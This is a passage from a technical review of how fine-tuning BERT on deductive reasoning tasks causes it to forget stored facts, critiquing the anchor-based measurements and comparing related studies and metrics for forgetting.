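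This is an inference from rounded percentages, but if it is correct, the model's score can only stay level or fall, because there are no anchors that it started out getting wrong and could improve on. Almost any change to the weights will reverse some close decisions, and "insect" ranked first with only 20.1%. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) recommends counting, item by item, both the answers that go from right to wrong (forgetting) and those that go from wrong to right (backward transfer). The anchors would measure only the forgetting. The backward transfer could be substantial, since the fine-tuned models that Wallat and colleagues tested lost facts but also gained many.

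Model sizes are also harder to compare because each model had its own set of anchors. BERT-large would have been tested on some sentences that BERT-base could never complete, and these may be easier to forget. But this can't explain BERT-large's Leap-of-Thought result under cloze-filling, where it completed only 5 anchors correctly, while DistilBERT completed 31 from a smaller set.

The comparison between the two objectives is more reliable because it doesn't depend on knowing the starting score. Both versions of BERT-base began with the same weights and, on this reading, were tested on the same anchors. The MLM version completed 67 of 287 Leap-of-Thought anchors, and the cloze-filling version completed 18. That difference is far too large to be explained by which sentences happened to be in the test.

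### Facts, or only likely words?

Calling the loss a loss of *knowledge* assumes that completing an anchor takes knowledge. The flea anchor does, because a model must have learned from its training text that fleas are insects. But "Both sexes have a throat ____" doesn't name the animal it describes, so BERT has no fact to recall and can only predict that "pouch" is a likely word after "throat". "Firefox is a web ____" names its subject, but "web" alone makes "browser" likely, and a model whose training text never included the word "Firefox" might well give the same answer. "The bird species is decreasing" doesn't name the species, and if "bird" were hidden, nothing in the rest of the sentence would lead a reader to it.

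The selection method tends to produce such sentences because it looks for a word, whereas the LAMA probe starts from a database of facts, with a prompt written for each one. Even LAMA-style prompts are open to a similar objection. Cao, Lin and colleagues found in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* that masked language models scored decently on earlier tests mainly because the prompts were biased in ways that suited quirks of the test data. A good score could thus reflect a well-chosen prompt more than a stored fact, and the anchors' wording was much less controlled than that of handwritten prompts.

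The anchors therefore measure a mixture of factual knowledge and the general skill of predicting words in Wikipedia text. Both may have declined. BERT spent thousands of updates on short, repetitive sentences made from templates, which are quite different from ordinary Wikipedia prose. Unlike Wallat and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues don't report a separate measurement of general word prediction, so their results don't show whether the model lost facts or became worse at completing sentences of any kind.

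As on the reasoning tests, only one answer counts as correct, which adds some noise. "Animal" would correctly complete the sentence about the flea, and "measure" would be reasonable for vapour density. For "A ____ can live up to 100 years", "tortoise" is a better answer than "bird". Yuan and colleagues note that standard scoring ignores synonyms and other feasible answers. This may not matter much for a single score, but it matters more when comparing scores before and after training, especially if the test keeps only anchors where BERT's first choice was the accepted word. Any move to an equally good word then counts as forgetting. In the printed examples, though, Yuan and colleagues judged by eye whether the answers were reasonable, and "substance", "-lid" and "hollow" are plainly worse than the words they replaced.

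### Comparisons that are missing

Yuan and colleagues' experiment can't establish that learning to deduce is what harms BERT's knowledge, though their title, which presents the finding as one about reasoning training, could easily suggest this to a reader. Every model they tested on the anchors was either untrained or trained on deduction, so there was no control group trained on another task.

Wallat and colleagues found that BERT also forgets when the new task involves no deduction of this kind. Even when they held the number of examples fixed, a model trained to rank passages by their relevance to a search forgot less than one trained to answer questions. But they used the LAMA prompts rather than anchors, so we can't subtract their figures from those of Yuan and colleagues to find how much of the loss is due to reasoning.

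A suitable control would change only the reasoning. It could use the same Wikidata sentences but shuffle the premises between examples, so that "A ____ can fly" follows statements about operating systems and religions. The templates, vocabulary, hidden answer words and number of updates (6,186) would stay the same, but there would be nothing to deduce. If the control model lost as much as the reasoning models on the anchors, the cause would be the narrow text or the updates themselves. If it lost much less, that would be evidence that the deduction was responsible. Shuffling would also change the task by forcing the model to predict the answers without help from the premises, so a second control might leave one copy of the answer somewhere in the input.

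The anchor test also omits the classifiers, which can't fill in blanks without a new output layer for predicting words. Adding one, as Wallat and colleagues did with their models, would have shown whether BERT also forgets when it learns to deduce without predicting any words.

This gap limits how far the result extends beyond BERT. Yuan and colleagues write that RoBERTa and other models show the same trends, and they give RoBERTa's scores for reworded premises and negation, but those scores all come from classifiers. Their evidence of forgetting comes from DistilBERT, BERT-base and BERT-large, which share a design and a vocabulary and were trained on much the same text. They did not test models that write text from left to right, as nearly all of today's large language models do, because they considered them too difficult to evaluate.

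## Why might a task-specific objective make the loss worse?

Yuan and colleagues suggest that BERT loses more knowledge with cloze-filling than with the MLM objective because cloze-filling is so specific to the task that it "might result in overfitting the task data". A model overfits when it learns patterns that hold in its training examples but not beyond them. The researchers inferred this explanation from their results and ran no experiment to test it.

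The conjecture combines two claims: that cloze-filling makes BERT overfit more than the MLM objective does, and that overfitting makes BERT forget more. An overfitted model usually does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. But the cloze-filling model scored 100% on the Wikidata test set, although none of the answers there had been answers in training. If it overfitted, it must have learned patterns that the test examples share with the training examples, such as their fixed templates, and only tests on altered examples can reveal this.

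### Negation, synonyms and paraphrases

One alteration was the added "not", which the trained models seemed to ignore on both Leap-of-Thought and the Wikidata set. On the Wikidata set, BERT-base still gave the original answer to 14.33% of negated prompts before training, 98.73% after training with the MLM objective, and 100% after training with cloze-filling. The classifier did no better, scoring 9.34% on negated conclusions, where guessing would score 50% and ignoring "not" altogether would score 5.28%.

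Yuan and colleagues call this a clear case of overfitting, but the rise exaggerates what BERT lost. Before training, BERT rarely gave the original answer to any prompt. On Leap-of-Thought, it did so less often for ordinary prompts (13.15%) than for negated ones (18.63%), so it showed no ability to handle negation there that training could have destroyed. It did show some on the Wikidata set, where adding "not" cut the figure from 27.07% to 14.33%. BERT had little chance to learn negation from the training data, because none of the 25 Wikidata templates contains "not" and Leap-of-Thought uses it in premises rather than conclusions.

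In other tests they altered the premises and left the conclusion unchanged. One program gave each word a 50% chance of being replaced with a synonym from WordNet. Whole sentences were paraphrased by PEGASUS, a language model fine-tuned for paraphrasing, and by a system that first reorders the parts of a sentence to vary the syntax. The table gives R@1 for BERT-base.

| Premises | Leap-of-Thought, MLM | Leap-of-Thought, cloze-filling | Wikidata, MLM | Wikidata, cloze-filling |
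|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 98.36% | 99.73% | 99.04% | 100% |
| with synonyms | 64.38% | 64.66% | 61.78% | 62.42% |
| paraphrased by PEGASUS | 64.66% | 50.96% | 49.36% | 51.27% |
| paraphrased with reordering | 9.32% | 0.55% | 27.39% | 31.21% |

The synonym test is weaker evidence than it appears because the published procedure doesn't exempt the answer word from replacement. In the printed example, "bird" becomes "fowl" and "raven" stays. If the program replaces "raven" too, the answer no longer appears in the premises, and a model that reaches the synonym by reasoning is marked wrong.

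The scores suggest that this happened often. The synonym test covered six models, three sizes of BERT with two objectives each. Their scores differ by at most four prompts out of 365 on Leap-of-Thought and eight out of 314 on the Wikidata set, but range from 47% to 77% on the PEGASUS paraphrases of Leap-of-Thought. Models that differ this much are unlikely to score so similarly unless the test itself limits their scores. A Wikidata example like the raven one mentions the answer once in its premises. If a quarter of the answers had no synonym and the program replaced half of the rest, the answer would remain in 62.5% of prompts. The six models scored between 60.19% and 62.74%. Leap-of-Thought premises usually repeat the answer, which makes a similar estimate harder. The classifier, which doesn't have to produce the missing word, fell only from 94.72% to 84.48%.

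The paraphrasing programs may also have dropped some answers, but scores on the paraphrases vary much more between models, so at least part of the fall in scores comes from the models. Similarly, *RobustLR*, a set of tests for models trained to deduce, found that RoBERTa and T5 models from earlier studies behaved inconsistently after minimal logical edits to the rules.

Reasoning training therefore seems to teach patterns narrower than logic. If these patterns explain why cloze-filling causes more forgetting than MLM, the cloze-filling models should be more fragile than the MLM models wherever they forget more. On Leap-of-Thought they are, at least on paraphrases. On the Wikidata set, they did much worse on the anchors but were slightly less fragile, for all three sizes of BERT and all three ways of rewording the premises. After cloze-filling on this set, BERT-large did best of the six models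 on reordered paraphrases, at 46.82%, but kept the least knowledge. Fragility under rewording is only one measure of overfitting, but by that measure the conjecture fails on one of the two datasets.

### Copying from the premises

The narrow pattern is probably copying, in which the model finds a particular noun in the premises and writes it in the blank. The test answers were new, so BERT could not have memorised them, and a copying rule would give the same answer with or without "not". One of the negated prompts shows how strong the pattern became. In its premises, perry (a drink made from pears) is an alcohol and not a tree, and alcohol is "capable of burn", in the dataset's awkward English, while trees are not. The prompt is "A ____ is not capable of burn".

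The premise about trees burning contains the answer word for word. Before training, BERT's top answer was "tree", with a probability of 52%. After training on cloze-filling, its top answer was "perry", with 99.99%. In the training examples, the correct answer was always the noun that the premises place in a category. The MLM model did not copy "perry" here; its top answer was "person", with only 3%. On a similar prompt about holly, however, it gave the copied word 72%.

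Copying could lead to forgetting because a model that copies well has almost no loss left to reduce, even if it has lost stored facts. Cloze-filling can even penalise correct recall. If BERT completes "A ____ can fly" with "bird" when the target is a different word, the loss treats this as an error and training makes "bird" less likely, although birds can fly.

The MLM objective gives BERT a small amount of practice at recalling facts, while cloze-filling gives it none. With its distractors, the Leap-of-Thought version of the raven example has 39 tokens. If the software hides "beak" in "A raven has a beak", BERT can't copy the word from elsewhere in the input, so it has to predict it from what it knows about ravens. "Bat" also occurs only once. Most of the other hidden words would be easy to copy or to guess from grammar.

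An anchor has no premises to copy from. A model that copied blindly would complete "A flea is a parasitic ____" with "flea", the only noun in the sentence, but the cloze-filling model answered "drone" with low confidence. It seems more likely that the copying rule didn't apply because there was nothing to copy, and that the model had no strong second way to answer. If so, putting "A perry is an alcohol" before the flea sentence might well make the model answer "perry" with confidence.

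### BERT after other kinds of training

*BERTnesia* allows a broader comparison, because Wallat and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on tasks that involve no deduction of this kind. They trained six models:

- one to rank passages by relevance to a search query, using MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages
- two to mark the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, using SQuAD 1 and the harder SQuAD 2, which adds 50,000 questions that the passage doesn't answer
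- one to tag names of people, places and organisations
- two with the MLM objective, on the text of MS MARCO and of SQuAD

They trained the new output layer for each of the twelve layers on randomly masked Wikipedia text, with the rest of the model frozen. Testing every layer reveals facts that testing only the last would miss. In the original BERT, for example, the tenth layer correctly completed "Rocky Balboa was born in ____" with "Philadelphia", but by the last layer that word had dropped to 26th.

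The first table gives P@1 in the last layer, with the best single layer's score in brackets. The figures come from the first version of Wallat and colleagues' study.

| Training after pretraining | Google-RE | T-REx | ConceptNet | SQuAD facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10% (15%) | 29% (34%) | 15% (21%) | 13% (20%) |
| ranking, MS MARCO | 6% (11%) | 23% (29%) | 12% (19%) | 10% (20%) |
| MLM, MS MARCO | 3% (7%) | 14% (21%) | 11% (17%) | 7% (12%) |
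| MLM, SQuAD | 4% (10%) | 15% (23%) | 9% (16%) | 6% (16%) |
| question answering, SQuAD 2 | 3% (9%) | 10% (19%) | 8% (16%) | 6% (13%) |
| question answering, SQuAD 1 | 3% (9%) | 6% (15%) | 7% (15%) | 5% (15%) |

Wallat and colleagues show the name tagger's LAMA scores only in graphs. All the models they plotted scored nearly the same up to the sixth layer, but the name tagger, like the SQuAD 2 model, lost knowledge quickly in its upper layers.

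The second table gives each model's loss when predicting hidden words in Wikipedia. It also gives the facts forgotten and gained across all layers, as a share of the facts found in the original BERT.

| Training after pretraining | Word-prediction loss | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.12 | – | – |
| ranking, MS MARCO | 2.06 | 35% | 17% |
| MLM, MS MARCO | 1.93 | 42% | 31% |
| MLM, SQuAD | 1.76 | 24% | 22% |
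| question answering, SQuAD 2 | 2.78 | 53% | 19% |
| question answering, SQuAD 1 | 2.93 | 55% | 16% |
| name tagging | 3.76 | – | – |

If a task-specific objective were harmful in itself, MLM training should preserve more knowledge than other training on the same text. It did on SQuAD, where question answering roughly doubled the share of facts forgotten compared with MLM. On MS MARCO, however, ranking preserved about as much as MLM. The ranking model forgot slightly less and had higher LAMA scores on all four sources, even though it outputs only a relevance score and gets no practice at filling blanks. The MLM model gained more new facts, so it would come out ahead in a count of all the facts that any layer can produce.

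Training a model to predict masked words doesn't guarantee that it retains facts either. Both MLM models generally scored worse on facts while improving at word prediction. Most masked words are common ones that a model can predict from grammar and topic, so the average prediction loss can fall even as the model assigns lower probability to the rarer words that complete a fact.

Wallat and colleagues suspect that BERT forgets facts that the new text seldom mentions. They searched MS MARCO and SQuAD for passages containing both the subject and the answer of a LAMA fact. MS MARCO had such passages for 38% of the T-REx facts and SQuAD for only 11%, but the facts were much rarer in MS MARCO, at about one per 700 passages compared with one per 30 in SQuAD. The MLM model trained on MS MARCO forgot twice as many T-REx facts as the one trained on SQuAD.

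They propose that ranking and question answering differ in their effects because ranking requires more knowledge. To find good passages for "How do you mow the lawn?", a model benefits from knowing that lawns have grass and that people cut it with lawnmowers. A question-answering model only has to select words from the passage it is given. This explanation fits the copying account of cloze-filling, which also trains BERT to take its answer from the input. It also fits Talmor and colleagues' success with RoBERTa, which could still use its knowledge of categories after training that often required it.

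But the comparison of 35% with 53% is not well controlled. Wallat and colleagues describe the dataset size as fixed, but the ranking model was trained on MS MARCO and the question-answering model on SQuAD 2. The ranking model also saw 12.8 million examples, about 40 times as many as the other model. The difference in required knowledge is a plausible explanation, but they did not test it separately from these other differences.

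### Which words the loss covers

Cloze-filling trains BERT on fewer words than the MLM objective does, and on a different kind of word. In the 39-token raven example, 25 tokens are full stops or words such as "a" and "can", which BERT predicts easily. The MLM objective selects about six tokens at a time and averages their losses, so the answer's loss has an average weight of about 1/39, compared with 1 under cloze-filling.

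An appendix to *BERTnesia* comes closest to testing this difference. Wallat and colleagues trained BERT on the passages that the LAMA facts came from. They hid only the answers to the facts in one set of runs, much as in cloze-filling, and random words in the other. The table shows the loss on Wikipedia text, with the typical probability of the right word in brackets.

| Passes over the data | Only answers hidden | Random words hidden |
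|---|---|---|
| none | 2.12 (12%) | 2.12 (12%) |
| 1 | 3.16 (4.3%) | 2.84 (5.8%) |
| 2 | 4.18 (1.5%) | 3.63 (2.6%) |
| 10 | 6.04 (0.2%) | 4.86 (0.8%) |

Hiding only the answers damaged BERT's general word prediction more every time, even though the text and the number of passes were the same. This is the best evidence that the choice of hidden words matters on its own, since neither deduction nor different data can explain the difference. BERT was trained on the LAMA facts here, so its scores on them can't be used to measure which facts it forgot. Hiding only the answers taught BERT more of these facts, with 36% correct on T-REx after ten passes compared with 26%.

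Some words may also do more damage than others. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, studied models with 4 to 32 billion weights that learned mathematics from another model's solutions. They trace forgetting to *confident conflicts*, tokens where the model strongly expects one word and the training text has another. To find them, they combine the probability of the correct word with the entropy of the prediction:

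*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*), with the sum running over every word *v* in the vocabulary.

Entropy is low when nearly all the probability is on a few words and high when it is spread across many. In a confident conflict, entropy is low and the correct word has a low probability.

We can see why such tokens might be harmful by working out one training step in the output layer. The step raises the correct word's score in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other word's score in proportion to that word's probability. Suppose the correct word in "A ____ can fly" is "raven", but BERT gives "bird" 90% and "raven" 1%. The step pushes "raven" up by 0.99 units and "bird" down by 0.90. If BERT had instead spread the other 99% evenly over a hundred other animals, "raven" would rise by the same amount, but each of the others would fall by only about 0.01. In the first case, nearly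 all the downward push falls on "bird", a completion that BERT had learned.

Diao and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that has to replace "ball" with "truncated icosahedron", much like replacing "bird" with "raven". When they left out the loss on tokens in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability, the models' scores on general tests hardly fell.

They then tried a gentler version that multiplies each token's loss by its entropy, scaled to between 0 and 1. In a 4-billion-weight model, this cut the average fall on three general tests from 4.6 points to 1.0. In a 9-billion-weight model, it cut the fall only from 6.0 to 3.9, so confident conflicts may not account for all the damage. The three tests measure a mixture of abilities, including following instructions as well as knowing facts.

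It is uncertain how far this applies to BERT. Before training, BERT-base preferred a word other than the accepted answer for 87% of the Leap-of-Thought prompts, so conflicts were common, but Yuan and colleagues don't report how its confidence varied over the whole dataset. In the perry example, BERT gave "tree" a probability of 52%, while in the holly example its top answer, "musician", had only 12%.

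### How long the training lasts

Both objectives were trained for three passes in batches of two, but they may not have changed the weights by the same amount. Once the cloze-filling model gives the right answer a probability of 99.99%, its loss is about 0.0001 and it has almost nothing left to learn. The MLM loss never gets that low, because many hidden words have several good candidates. One might therefore expect MLM training to keep changing BERT for longer and make it forget more.

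The opposite happened, but this doesn't rule out excess training as a cause. AdamW, the usual optimiser for fine-tuning BERT, rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so even very small gradients can keep moving the weights. If cloze-filling had reached its final task score early in the first pass, most of its updates would not have improved that score but could still have caused forgetting. Anchor scores at several points during training would show whether this happened, but Yuan and colleagues report only the final ones.

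Results from other models suggest that the amount of training matters less than its content. The ranking model in *BERTnesia* was trained for about 100,000 updates, four times as many as the model trained on SQuAD 2, and forgot less. But Wallat and colleagues took the ranking model's settings from an earlier study and don't give its learning rate, so each update may have been smaller.

### New facts and false statements

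BERT might also forget because the training sentences contain claims that are false or new to it. False claims are probably a small part of the problem. The program that generated Leap-of-Thought turns a false fact into a true negative sentence, such as "A chicken does not have horns", so most of its premises are true, though some are errors like "A plant is an actor". False premises also don't explain why cloze-filling did worse. Under the MLM objective, BERT sometimes has to predict "actor" in that sentence, while under cloze-filling the word is only part of the input. If learning false premises were the main cause, the MLM model should have forgotten more.

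Fine-tuning a model on true but unfamiliar facts can do a lot of damage. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights to answer short questions from memory, such as "What is the capital of France?". They call a wrong answer a hallucination if the model answered the same question correctly before.

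They first used a method called SLiCK to grade every fact by how reliably the model already knew it. The model answers each question 20 times, each time after seeing three different worked examples. A fact is *HighlyKnown* if the model's top answer is right every time and *MaybeKnown* if it is right only sometimes. It is *WeaklyKnown* if the right answer is never the top one but does sometimes appear, and *Unknown* if the right answer never appears. These grades help separate learning to answer questions from learning facts, because training on HighlyKnown facts teaches only the format, while training on Unknown facts also adds knowledge.

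The main experiment trained the model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on HighlyKnown facts that were not in the training set. The table gives final scores for the smallest model.

| Training | Unknown facts learned | Untrained known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| known and unknown facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| known and unknown facts, changing only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
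| known and unknown facts, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

When the model was trained on both well-known and unknown facts, it learned the format within two passes, and its score on the untrained facts peaked at 93%. The score then fell by 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. It stayed high throughout when the training data contained no unknown facts. Long fine-tuning on a narrow format therefore did not harm the model's recall of well-known facts, which counts against explanations based on the amount of training alone.

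Accuracy fell more on less secure knowledge. It dropped from 64% to 43% on MaybeKnown facts. Accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts was worst when the training included only known facts, falling from about 16% to below 5%. The anchors may resemble these groups more than the HighlyKnown one, because BERT probably had to complete each of them correctly only once. It gave "insect" a probability of only 20% in the sentence about the flea, and such an answer might change with the surrounding prompt, let alone after thousands of updates.

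Kaplan and colleagues tested three explanations for the damage: fine-tuning might teach the model to give an answer whether or not it knows one, new facts might take up limited storage space, or new facts might interfere with similar old ones. They taught the model invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. A million name-like places lowered its score on real places by 39 points, but a million random labels lowered it by no more than 4. The first two explanations don't predict this difference, since the number of new facts was the same.

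In a further test with 10,000 places, they made the names gradually less like real ones. The loss shrank in step, from 10.3 points to 7.2, 3.8 and 2.1. They summarise the pattern in an approximate formula for the chance that the model forgets an old fact:

*P*(forget) ≈ *g*( *m* / (*η* √(*S*/*d*)) )

Here *m* is the correct answer's lead in score over its nearest rival before training, *η* is the learning rate, and *d* is the number of entries in the vector that represents the subject. *S* is the sum of the squared similarities between the old subject and each new one. Because the function *g* is decreasing, forgetting becomes more likely with more new facts, closer similarity or a higher learning rate, and less likely with a larger lead. This extends the rule from Ren and colleagues, in which the effect of one training step depends on how similar the two examples are.

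Their proposed fix, self-distillation, keeps the model's predictions close to those it made earlier. They train for one pass on known facts, save a copy of the model, and then continue with a combined loss:

*L* = *L*(task) + *λ* · KL(saved copy, current model)

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and *λ* sets how strongly the loss penalises this difference. The model still learned nearly all the new facts, and its score on the old ones ended only about two points below the peak. Penalising changes in the weights worked much less well, leaving scores between 80% and 83%.

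The anchors are close in meaning to the reasoning data by design, so interference between similar subjects could account for much of what BERT lost under either objective. Interference less clearly explains the gap between the two objectives. The questions that Kaplan and colleagues used have no premises, so a model can answer them only by storing the facts. A cloze-filling model can find its answer in the input, so it needs to store very little. It might even need to store fewer new facts than an MLM model, which sometimes has to predict a premise word that appears nowhere else.

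Self-distillation suggests another way the MLM objective could protect knowledge. The objective covers all kinds of words, so it penalises BERT for drifting from many predictions that were already good, whereas cloze-filling leaves every prediction but one free to drift. Clavié and colleagues' result with ModernBERT is a reason not to rely too heavily on this explanation, since adding masked words with meaningless labels helped at least as much as adding those with real labels.

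### An experiment to separate the explanations

These explanations lead to different predictions, and BERT-base is small enough that testing them would take little compute. One could start from ordinary cloze-filling on the Wikidata set, change one feature at a time, and see which change preserves the most knowledge.

| Change to cloze-filling | BERT should forget less if the cause is |
|---|---|
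| hide one random word per example instead of the answer | the kind of word |
| hide the answer and several other words | the small number of words |
| leave out examples where BERT strongly prefers another word | confident conflicts |
| stop once the task score levels off | excess training |
| use only conclusions that BERT can complete without premises | new facts |
| make the answer depend on a fact missing from the premises | copying |

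The last change needs a new kind of prompt. The premises could be "A bird can fly" and "A fish can swim", followed by "A raven can ____". The training loss would still cover a single word that appears in the premises, but BERT would have to know that a raven is a bird to choose the right word. If this version preserved much more knowledge than ordinary cloze-filling, the narrowness of the objective would not be the main problem.

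Each version would need several runs with different random seeds, and the versions would need to be compared both at equal task scores and after equal numbers of updates. At each comparison point, one could measure the anchors with and without irrelevant premises, the LAMA facts, word prediction in Wikipedia, and accuracy on paraphrases that keep the answer word. Accuracy on the paraphrases would help test the original conjecture. If overfitting deepens forgetting, the versions that depend most on the exact wording of the premises should also lose the most knowledge.

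## Which other tests measure retained knowledge, and what does each miss?

Tests of retained knowledge score a model's answers on a task, so a lower score can mean that the model has lost facts or that it now handles the task differently. The score can also stay steady even though the model has lost facts. The table compares five kinds of test. The anchors are a kind of cloze probe.

| Test | Task | Score | What else can lower the score | Losses it can miss |
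|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze probe | fill in the blank in a statement of fact | share of first choices that are correct | a wording that suits the trained model less well | facts the model can still guess |
| Average benchmark score | answer exam questions, often multiple choice | share correct | answers in the wrong format | losses offset by gains on other questions |
| Item-by-item comparison | answer the same questions before and after training | share that go from right to wrong | lucky guesses the first time | facts the questions don't cover |
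| Capability suite | many kinds of task, including following instructions and using tools | change relative to the original model | a change of style that users may want | losses offset by gains within one task |
| Loss on general text | predict words in ordinary text | average loss | text that differs from the new training data | facts, which depend on few of the words |

### The same fact in different words

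*How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tested BERT with new wordings of the LAMA prompts. For "DirectX is developed by ____", BERT gave "Intel" a probability of 35% and the correct answer, "Microsoft", 11%. For "DirectX is created by ____", "Microsoft" ranked first, although its probability was still only 11%. Someone who used only the first prompt would conclude that BERT had not learned who makes DirectX.

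"How Can We Know What Language Models Know?" found more wordings by collecting phrases that link the subject and the answer in Wikipedia sentences, and by translating existing prompts into German and back. Choosing the best single wording for each of the 41 relations in T-REx raised BERT-base's accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1%, and combining several wordings raised it to 39.6%. Accuracy is 52.6% if a fact counts as known when any of the wordings produces the right answer, but that count is generous because every extra wording gives the model another chance to be right by luck.

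Changing one word in a prompt can greatly affect accuracy. Replacing "plays in ____ position" with "plays at ____ position" raised accuracy on that relation by 23 points. Replacing "is a subclass of" with "is a type of" also produced a 23-point gain, and the largest gain, 60 points, came from replacing "is affiliated with the ____ religion" with "who converted to ____".

Fine-tuning can change which prompt wordings a model completes correctly. If the model gets worse at the only wording a test uses, the result looks like forgetting even if the model has retained the fact. Changes of this kind could also hide forgetting in the BERT models that Yuan and colleagues trained on Wikidata. One of their templates, "[X] is a subclass of [Y]", has the same wording as the LAMA prompt that BERT handled badly. After training on sentences of this form, BERT might complete more of LAMA's category prompts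 without having learned any new categories, and this gain could offset the loss of other facts in the overall score.

One remedy is to test every fact in several wordings. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) present ParaRel, a collection of 328 paraphrases for 38 relations. A model is consistent if its answer stays the same when the wording changes. Every model they tested had poor consistency, though results varied widely between relations.

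Consistency isn't the same as knowledge, since a model that answered "French" to every question about native languages would be perfectly consistent. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) explains that ParaRel also limits the model to a list of candidate answers for each relation. The list rules out fragments such as "-lid", which one of the trained BERT models gave for an anchor. But a model might still pick the right word from the list when it would no longer produce that word without it.

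The choice of wordings can also favour one of the models being compared. Jiang and colleagues found that a combination of prompts tuned on BERT-large worked just as well on BERT-base. But ERNIE, a model with added information about named entities, scored up to 3.6 points lower with a combination tuned on BERT than with one tuned on ERNIE itself. Choosing the wordings that work best for the original model and then using them on the fine-tuned one will tend to exaggerate forgetting.

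### Right answers without the fact

For some relations, one answer is much more common than the rest. In T-REx, more than half of the people in the native-language questions speak French. A program that always gave the most common answer for each relation would score 22.0%, while BERT-base scores 31.1%. A model could lose nearly all its knowledge of individual people and places and drop only nine points if it still knew which answers were common. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculate accuracy separately for each distinct answer and average the results, so that "French" counts no more than any other language. On this measure, the program scores 2.2% and BERT-base 22.8%.

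A model can also guess a fact from a person's name. Wallat and colleagues cite a finding by Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2020) that BERT tends to predict French citizenship for people with French-sounding names. Poerner and colleagues removed the facts that were easy to guess in such ways, which cut the average number of facts per relation in T-REx from 830 to 661. BERT scored much lower on the remaining facts.

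Guessing from names can hide forgetting. If training erases the facts BERT stored about a French politician, BERT may still answer correctly from the politician's name. Guessing can also make BERT appear to have forgotten facts it never stored, because training that weakens the link between names and countries would lower the score for those facts too.

LAMA accepts only single-token answers, so the names it tests are mostly common ones, and BERT has probably seen the facts about them often. Kaplan and colleagues found that models forget a fact more easily when the right answer has only a small lead over the alternatives, so rarer facts may be forgotten first, and LAMA would miss many of them. A small change in which name a model prefers can also look like lost knowledge. If the model begins to write "United States", only "United" fits in the blank, and this counts as wrong if the test expects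 "America".

The length of the answers may change which of two models scores higher on a knowledge test. KnowBert, a version of BERT with added information from knowledge bases, scored 26.2% on T-REx, below BERT's 31.1%. Its developers had found that it beat BERT on a test that included longer names, and Jiang and colleagues think this difference in length probably explains the reversal.

### When gains hide losses

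Larger models can write full answers, so developers usually test them with exam-style benchmarks and compare the average score before and after training. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly both times. It may have kept all 800 correct answers, or lost 200 and gained 200 others. The average is the same in both cases, but a user who relied on a lost answer is worse off in the second.

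Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues propose comparing the answers question by question in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. Each question has one of four outcomes:

| Before training | After training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | retention |
| right | wrong | forgetting |
| wrong | right | backward transfer |
| wrong | wrong | non-acquisition |

With *N* questions, the two measures of change are

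*F* = (number that go from right to wrong) / *N*

*BT* = (number that go from wrong to right) / *N*.

The change in average accuracy equals backward transfer minus forgetting (*BT* − *F*), so it doesn't show how large either one is. Harmon and colleagues found 8.4% forgetting and 9.7% backward transfer in a 7-billion-weight model trained to reason, while its accuracy, corrected for guessing, rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

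### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, a model can guess right on a question before training and wrong afterward, without any change in what it knows. Harmon and colleagues estimate how often this happens by assuming that the model either knows the answer or guesses at random among the *k* options. With four options, it guesses wrong three times for every time it guesses right, so there are a third as many lucky answers as wrong ones. In general, if *a* is the accuracy before training, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly by luck is (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1).

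For luck alone to look like forgetting, the model must guess right before training and be wrong afterwards. If *b* is the accuracy after training, and the guesses before and after are independent, they estimate this share as

*F*(chance) = [(1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1)] × (1 − *b*).

Corrected forgetting is *F* − *F*(chance), or zero if that is negative. The correction for backward transfer is the same size, so both measures fall equally unless one reaches zero.

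If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and no wrong answers become right, raw forgetting is 10%. The share of lucky answers before training is 0.20/3, or 6.7%. Multiplying this by the 30% error rate after training gives 2%, which leaves corrected forgetting of 8%. The paper gives "about 6%" for the same example, in both the October 2025 version and the final ICLR 2026 version, which appears to be a slip.

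Forgetting also has a ceiling, because a model can't forget what it never knew. The share of answers it truly knew before training is

*F*(max) = (*ka* − 1)/(*k* − 1),

which is 73.3% in this example. For a model that starts at 30%, only slightly better than guessing, the ceiling is 6.7%. Low forgetting in such a model would say little about how well the training preserved knowledge.

The example is simple but unlikely, because a model that guesses should also turn some wrong answers into right ones. The table compares the example with a model that either knows or guesses each answer, as assumed, and learns nothing new.

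| 1,000 questions, accuracy falls from 80% to 70% | No questions gained | Model knows or guesses |
|---|---|---|
| right both times | 700 | 650 |
| right, then wrong | 100 | 150 |
| wrong, then right | 0 | 50 |
| wrong both times | 200 | 150 |
| raw forgetting | 10% | 15% |
| corrected forgetting | 8% | 13% |
| corrected backward transfer | 0% | 3% |

The second model initially answers 733 questions correctly from knowledge and another 67 by lucky guesses. Training erases 133 of the known answers, so the model then guesses on 400 questions and gets 100 right. Its corrected forgetting is 13%, close to the true loss of 13.3%, but its measured backward transfer is 3% even though it learned nothing.

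The correction can be too small because the model will probably have to guess again on the questions it guessed on before training. If we test the original model twice with no training in between, about 50 of its 67 lucky answers will be wrong the second time, because each new guess has a 75% chance of failing. Raw forgetting would be 5%. The formula uses the overall error rate of 20% instead of 75%, so it subtracts only 1.3%, and the unchanged model appears to have forgotten 3.7%.

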